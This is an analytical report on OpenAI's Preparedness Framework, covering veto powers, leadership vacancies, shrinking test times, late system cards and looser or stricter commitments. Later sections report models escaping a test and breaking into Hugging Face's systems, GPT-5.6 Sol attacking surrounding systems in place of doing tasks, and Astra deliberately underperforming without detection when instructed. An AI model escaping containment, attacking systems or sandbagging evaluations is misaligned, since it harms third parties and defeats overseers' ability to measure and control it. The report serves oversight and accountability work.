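*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, had called for something close to this. It argued that a risky release, or a decision to continue development past a checkpoint, should need the agreement of four separate groups, each with a "big red button" for emergencies. It compared the 2023 arrangement to the one before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it.

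OpenAI's version has some gaps. Its vetoes cover training, but under the 2025 rules the chief executive decides on release. The listed veto holders include Saachi Jain, the head of safety, but not the head of Preparedness. Jain reports to Mia Glaese. If Glaese is the research executive who reviews a run, Jain would have to veto something her own manager had approved. She would be entitled to do so, but it would take courage. It is also unclear whether Altman could override a veto.

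By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. Models now train without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is a considerable improvement on August, when the alert and the staff's decision could each take half an hour, though the 35 seconds don't include any time before the order is given.

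The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October included Jasmine Wang, who had helped build the new process. She had co-led the safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They addressed the letter to the SSC, SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, as the groups responsible for overseeing safety, but not to a head of Preparedness.

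### The post, the committee and the chief executive

Throughout this period, the chief executive made the final decision on releases. The board could reverse that decision but has never publicly done so. Under the 2023 rules, the head of Preparedness had power through a team that produced the score that could bar a release and reported it to the directors every month. OpenAI removed both the score and the monthly reports from the rules in April 2025, when Preparedness already had no head, and this change took away more formal power than any of the departures did.

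A ten-month vacancy at the head of Preparedness can weaken OpenAI's caution even if the missing manager would have had no vote. If the Safety Advisory Group had a veto, a bad result could stop a launch even if nobody persuasive presented it, so it would matter less who ran Preparedness. But when one executive can accept the risk alone, much depends on whether someone that executive respects argues against doing so. Madry may have been such a person, if the former colleague who called him "empowered" was right.

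Altman may well use his discretion carefully, as the shelved Astra launch suggests. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. But his support for limits does not bind him as chief executive. OpenAI could add a binding limit to its next framework with a single rule that only the board may approve a model's release when SAG finds its safeguards inadequate.

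## Whether testing and safeguards weakened as the leaders changed

OpenAI's safety record does not closely follow the changes in Preparedness's leadership. Testers had about a week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in 2024, when Madry led the team. The Hugging Face incident came to light in July 2026, when Scandinaro probably still led it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in 2025, when the team had no publicly named head.

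Critics who think products displaced risk work would expect testing to have got worse as leaders left, while OpenAI's leaders would expect it to have held steady or improved. Different columns of the table offer support for each view.

| Period | Main releases | Highest level assigned | Safety reports | Reported test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, October 2023 to July 2024 | GPT-4o | Medium | Published about three months after release | A week, or nine days |
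| Candela and Weng, July 2024 to March 2025 | o1, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5 | Medium | One came weeks late; another included results for a different version of the model | Days, for some models |
| Nobody named, March 2025 to February 2026 | GPT-4.1, o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | High in biology | None for GPT-4.1 at launch | Less than a week for some testers of o3 |
| Scandinaro, February to July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity as well | No reported gap | Not known |
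| Nobody named, from the end of July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Published on the day of release | Not known |

### The week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that testers squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post anonymously.

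Meyer, also citing unnamed sources, puts the time at nine days. The two figures may describe the same tests, since a working week plus the weekends on either side is nine days. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI released the model despite concerns that it was too risky and that testers had not had enough time.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", admitted that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that he had seen in April that time would be short. He had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human testers waiting in several cities, at a cost of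 hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week had been enough to finish the tests, but he did not want to work that way again.

The fallback is the most reassuring part of this account, because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by releasing a weaker model without delaying the launch. But the plan depended on the testers finding the problem within the week and on SAG recognising it. The team had to warn SAG that it would have little time to study the results.

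Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI's published results support that expectation. Paul (2024), in *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model comes with ‘medium’ risk*, reported an overall rating of medium, which the 2023 rules allowed for release. Persuasion was the only category rated that high. According to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*, the model's political articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

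OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* also describes a much longer period of testing, in which more than 100 outside red teamers, working in 45 languages, had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. This period covered about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. The length of GPT-4o's testing can therefore be correctly given as a week, nine days or nearly four months. The one-week figure is the relevant one for Preparedness because it covers the catastrophic-risk tests.

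### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the new schedule with the six months testers had for GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that some testers of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, got less than a week.

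Testing time had already fallen sharply before the first change of leadership. The comparison with GPT-4 makes the fall look more recent than it was, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 before the Preparedness team existed. By the first major launch under the framework, when Madry led the team, the key tests took only about a week. The 2025 report describes much the same pace a year later. It mostly concerns Candela's time in charge, and only the complaint about o3 clearly falls in the weeks after he left. The later heads seem not to have restored the lost testing time, despite OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o.

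A shorter test can be as good as a longer one. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient through automation and still checked its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI also told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous".

Automation works well for some tests. A computer can put thousands of questions about laboratory problems to a model overnight and mark the answers, but it cannot speed up a study in which beginners try to carry out a real laboratory procedure. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires automated tests for every covered model. SAG can request the slower studies, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", when it wants more evidence.

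Automated tests also cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) repeats a Financial Times report that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team with a week would have missed them unless it knew where to look. By 2025 OpenAI's testers knew much more about where to look, so they could reasonably have needed less time than in 2022, but probably not that much less.

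Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, instead of the version it released. The Decoder reports that one former technical employee called this bad practice and that OpenAI defended it. Early testing is useful and is the main advantage of putting safety staff inside model development. The risk is that the model changes after its last test. If OpenAI improves a model's knowledge of biology in the final week of training, a test from the week before may understate what the released model can do.

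### Late and missing safety reports

Before the UK's 2023 summit, OpenAI called system cards a key part of its approach to accountability. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it committed to publishing safety results for its frontier models. No law required the reports at the time, as Steven Adler, the former AGI Readiness researcher, told TechCrunch (2025).

OpenAI kept to the practice for most of its main models under Candela and Weng. It published the *o1 System Card* for a preview version in September 2024 and a new edition for o1 itself in December, followed by the *o3-mini System Card* in January 2025 and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* in February. There were lapses from 2024 onwards, however:

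- **GPT-4o:** The report appeared in August 2024, about three months after the model. Madry had led the team at the launch, but had moved to other work by the time OpenAI published the results.
- **o1:** TechCrunch noted that the December report contained benchmark results for a different version from the one OpenAI released.
- **Deep research:** OpenAI released this web-searching tool in February 2025, weeks before its safety report. In the report it said that it had tested the tool before the first release, so the delay was in telling the public.
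- **GPT-4.1:** OpenAI released this family of models on 14 April 2025 with no system card, although it outperformed some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming, according to AllSides (2025).

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model." That is defensible for catastrophic risk, since the company was about to release a stronger model, o3, with its own card, and a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and it had called deep research a frontier model in its report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that AI companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI could have avoided the argument by publishing a few pages of results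 for GPT-4.1.

Of these lapses, only the one involving GPT-4.1 occurred while Preparedness had no named head. It is also the only one in which OpenAI decided not to publish a report at all. The vacancy may have mattered, since a head of Preparedness might have insisted on a report. But there is no evidence that anyone in the company asked for one and was overruled, and OpenAI had already been publishing reports late for almost a year.

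### Which promises became looser

The 2025 framework came out the day after GPT-4.1. It weakened several commitments that OpenAI had made in 2023 and strengthened a few others.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tested before release | Left to product rules and investigations of misuse | Looser |
| Models specially trained for misuse | Part of the tests | Mentioned as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Looser |
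| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if OpenAI foresees a severe risk | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available | Looser |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | A lower priority | Looser |
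| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions | Looser |
| Internal use | No separate rule | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use, if it is High in cybersecurity | Stricter |
| Proof that safeguards work | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | A report on each route to severe harm and the evidence for each safeguard | Stricter |

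Adler focused on the change concerning "fine-tuned" models, which testers train further on a narrow subject, such as virology, to find out what a determined person could get from them. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test such models. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he also said he was "overall happy" with the update, which had probably taken a lot of work that OpenAI was not required to do.

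OpenAI narrowed this commitment but did not drop it. Its testers must still use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and should match their methods to the access an attacker would have. As an example, the company says testers might fine-tune models whose weights it will publish, since anyone can then retrain them. This approach makes sense for ordinary users of a closed model, who cannot retrain it, but works less well for a thief who steals the weights. A model that never refuses is a fair substitute for a stolen model with its protections removed, but not for a stolen model that has also been trained on more virology.

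OpenAI had apparently stopped keeping the promise before it changed the wording. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had run the promised tests only on older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task, but gave no such result for newer models. Adler thought the original commitment had set an admirably high standard, and that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not meeting it. The new text at least made the lower standard public. Candela had worked closely on the new text, so his departure does little to explain the change.

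Opinion on persuasion was also divided. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called downgrading it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune that the risk is hard to test before release and that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle it. The researcher is probably right about the difficulty of testing, but OpenAI stopped tracking the only category that had raised GPT-4o's risk rating to Medium. Bogen said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their models were "inching up" on them.

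The clause about rivals drew the harshest reactions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it as a sign that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw a race to the bottom. OpenAI partly addressed this in its announcement by listing the conditions it would have to meet before making an adjustment. It does not seem to have announced one so far.

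Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models. This exaggerates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk score after safeguards. Under both versions of the framework, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous capabilities if it judged the protections good enough.

### Which promises became stricter

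OpenAI had a good reason to replace its old way of checking safeguards, which it called "flawed" in the 2025 change log. A model that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses to explain gets a low score when testers repeat the original questions. That score is weak evidence that an attacker couldn't get around the refusals with a cleverly worded request. The new Safeguards Report has to list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to particular protections, give evidence that those protections work, and estimate the risk that remains.

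OpenAI also changed the risk levels, making some easier to reach and others harder. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects without human help. In 2025, it was enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems. This lower threshold triggers the strictest safeguards sooner. OpenAI used the new wording when it rated Astra, which might not have met the old version of that condition. But a second route to Critical, through new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, was the same in both versions.

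OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for AI research in 2025. Under the 2023 version, a model could reach Critical by independently finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 rate over several months. In biology, OpenAI moved models that let anyone create a known threat from Critical to High.

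In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels. He accepted that they might have had no practical effect, but thought they helped people compare how dangerous different models were. Without them, outsiders cannot see a model move from harmless to almost High. Their removal also makes it harder to compare the periods before and after April 2025.

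### The first High ratings

OpenAI applied the stricter rules within months. By its own account a year later, it set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

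OpenAI's choice of the higher, more burdensome risk rating after an inconclusive result is the best evidence that catastrophic-risk work survived the vacancy. The company could easily have used the uncertainty to justify rating the model just below the threshold. Although Preparedness had no named head, staff still ran the tests and persuaded the company's leadership to act on them.

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, followed in February 2026. Scandinaro had just arrived, so most of the credit for the model's testing belongs to people who worked on it while the post was vacant.

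However, High ratings do not prove that testing improved. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks. A High rating a few months later mostly reflects a more capable model, and unchanged tests could have produced the same rating. The precautionary decision in July 2025 is stronger evidence than the rating.

### The Hugging Face incident

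In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and a stronger model that was not yet public had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that safety experts thought the models might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's rules required a pause in development. If they were right, the tests had underestimated a dangerous capability, which is the mistake OpenAI created Preparedness to prevent. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September.

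OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do, Constantin reported. In its defence, OpenAI says that it had turned off its normal safeguards for the test, and that later tests suggest those safeguards would have prevented the incident (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). This defence is relevant to customers, who use the model with safeguards on, but it does not excuse the lack of containment. Testers have to remove a model's refusals to measure what it can do, so the test environment must be strong enough to contain it.

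OpenAI had not weakened its monitoring before the incident. In August 2026 it said it had concentrated on models its own staff were using and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had never monitored every run in which a model used tools. The models became too capable for safeguards that had stayed roughly the same. A head of Preparedness with time to look ahead might have noticed this, since forecasting was one of the team's original duties. But the team had a named head in the months before the incident, and that was not enough to prevent it.

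### Astra and its safeguards

The monitoring OpenAI introduced in response adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company now requires it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI will not devote computing power to safety, though the company made the change only after an accident.

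OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating partly on tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, accepting that this would also delay legitimate work, including efforts to fix security flaws.

Some of the improvement is measurable. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's other filters and its checks on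 suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult task properly. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI released Astra with a system card on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating and almost four weeks after first saying the model might reach that level.

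OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from the same release, reports that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without detection. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if a model can hide a capability, a low score on future tests is weaker evidence that it lacks that capability, however long the testers have. Astra's safeguards are stronger than those of any earlier OpenAI model, but one of the methods for checking such models has become less reliable.

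### How much the dates can show

Five periods are too few to establish that leadership made a difference. Even a ranking from best to worst that put the two periods without a named head last would occur by chance one time in ten if leadership had no effect. The actual record is much less clear, with hurried tests in the first period, a serious accident in the fourth, and important safety decisions in the third and fifth.

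The effects of one head's work can also appear under the next. OpenAI tested GPT-4o under one head and published the results under the next. A head who builds a good biology test may have left by the time it detects a problem, and the effects of neglect can take just as long to appear.

OpenAI's models changed even more than its managers did. A week of testing may have been enough for GPT-4o, which was well below the High capability level in biology, and far too little for a model that can find its own way into protected systems. Keeping the same test time for more dangerous models therefore lowers the standard. But a model with better safeguards can still cause a worse accident than its predecessor because it can do more. Judging the 2024 team by its number of incidents would make it look excellent, mainly because its models could not have broken into anything important.

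Competition grew over the same years and also affected companies that had not lost a head of Preparedness. Obsolete noted in April 2025 that Google still had not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July 2026 and stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's turnover cannot explain either case. Pressure to release quickly better explains the lapses of spring 2025, and the rapid growth of models' hacking ability better explains the accidents of summer 2026, though a strong head of Preparedness might have helped OpenAI deal with both.

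Most of the favourable evidence comes from OpenAI, and most of the unfavourable evidence comes from people who talked to reporters. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised the company for disclosing facts about Astra that went against its own interest, but noted that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold and did the assessment itself. The evidence on testing time is the weakest part of the record, because it became public only through leaks. Nobody has published comparable figures for the models released since o3. Testers may now have enough time, or they may have become more cautious about talking to reporters.
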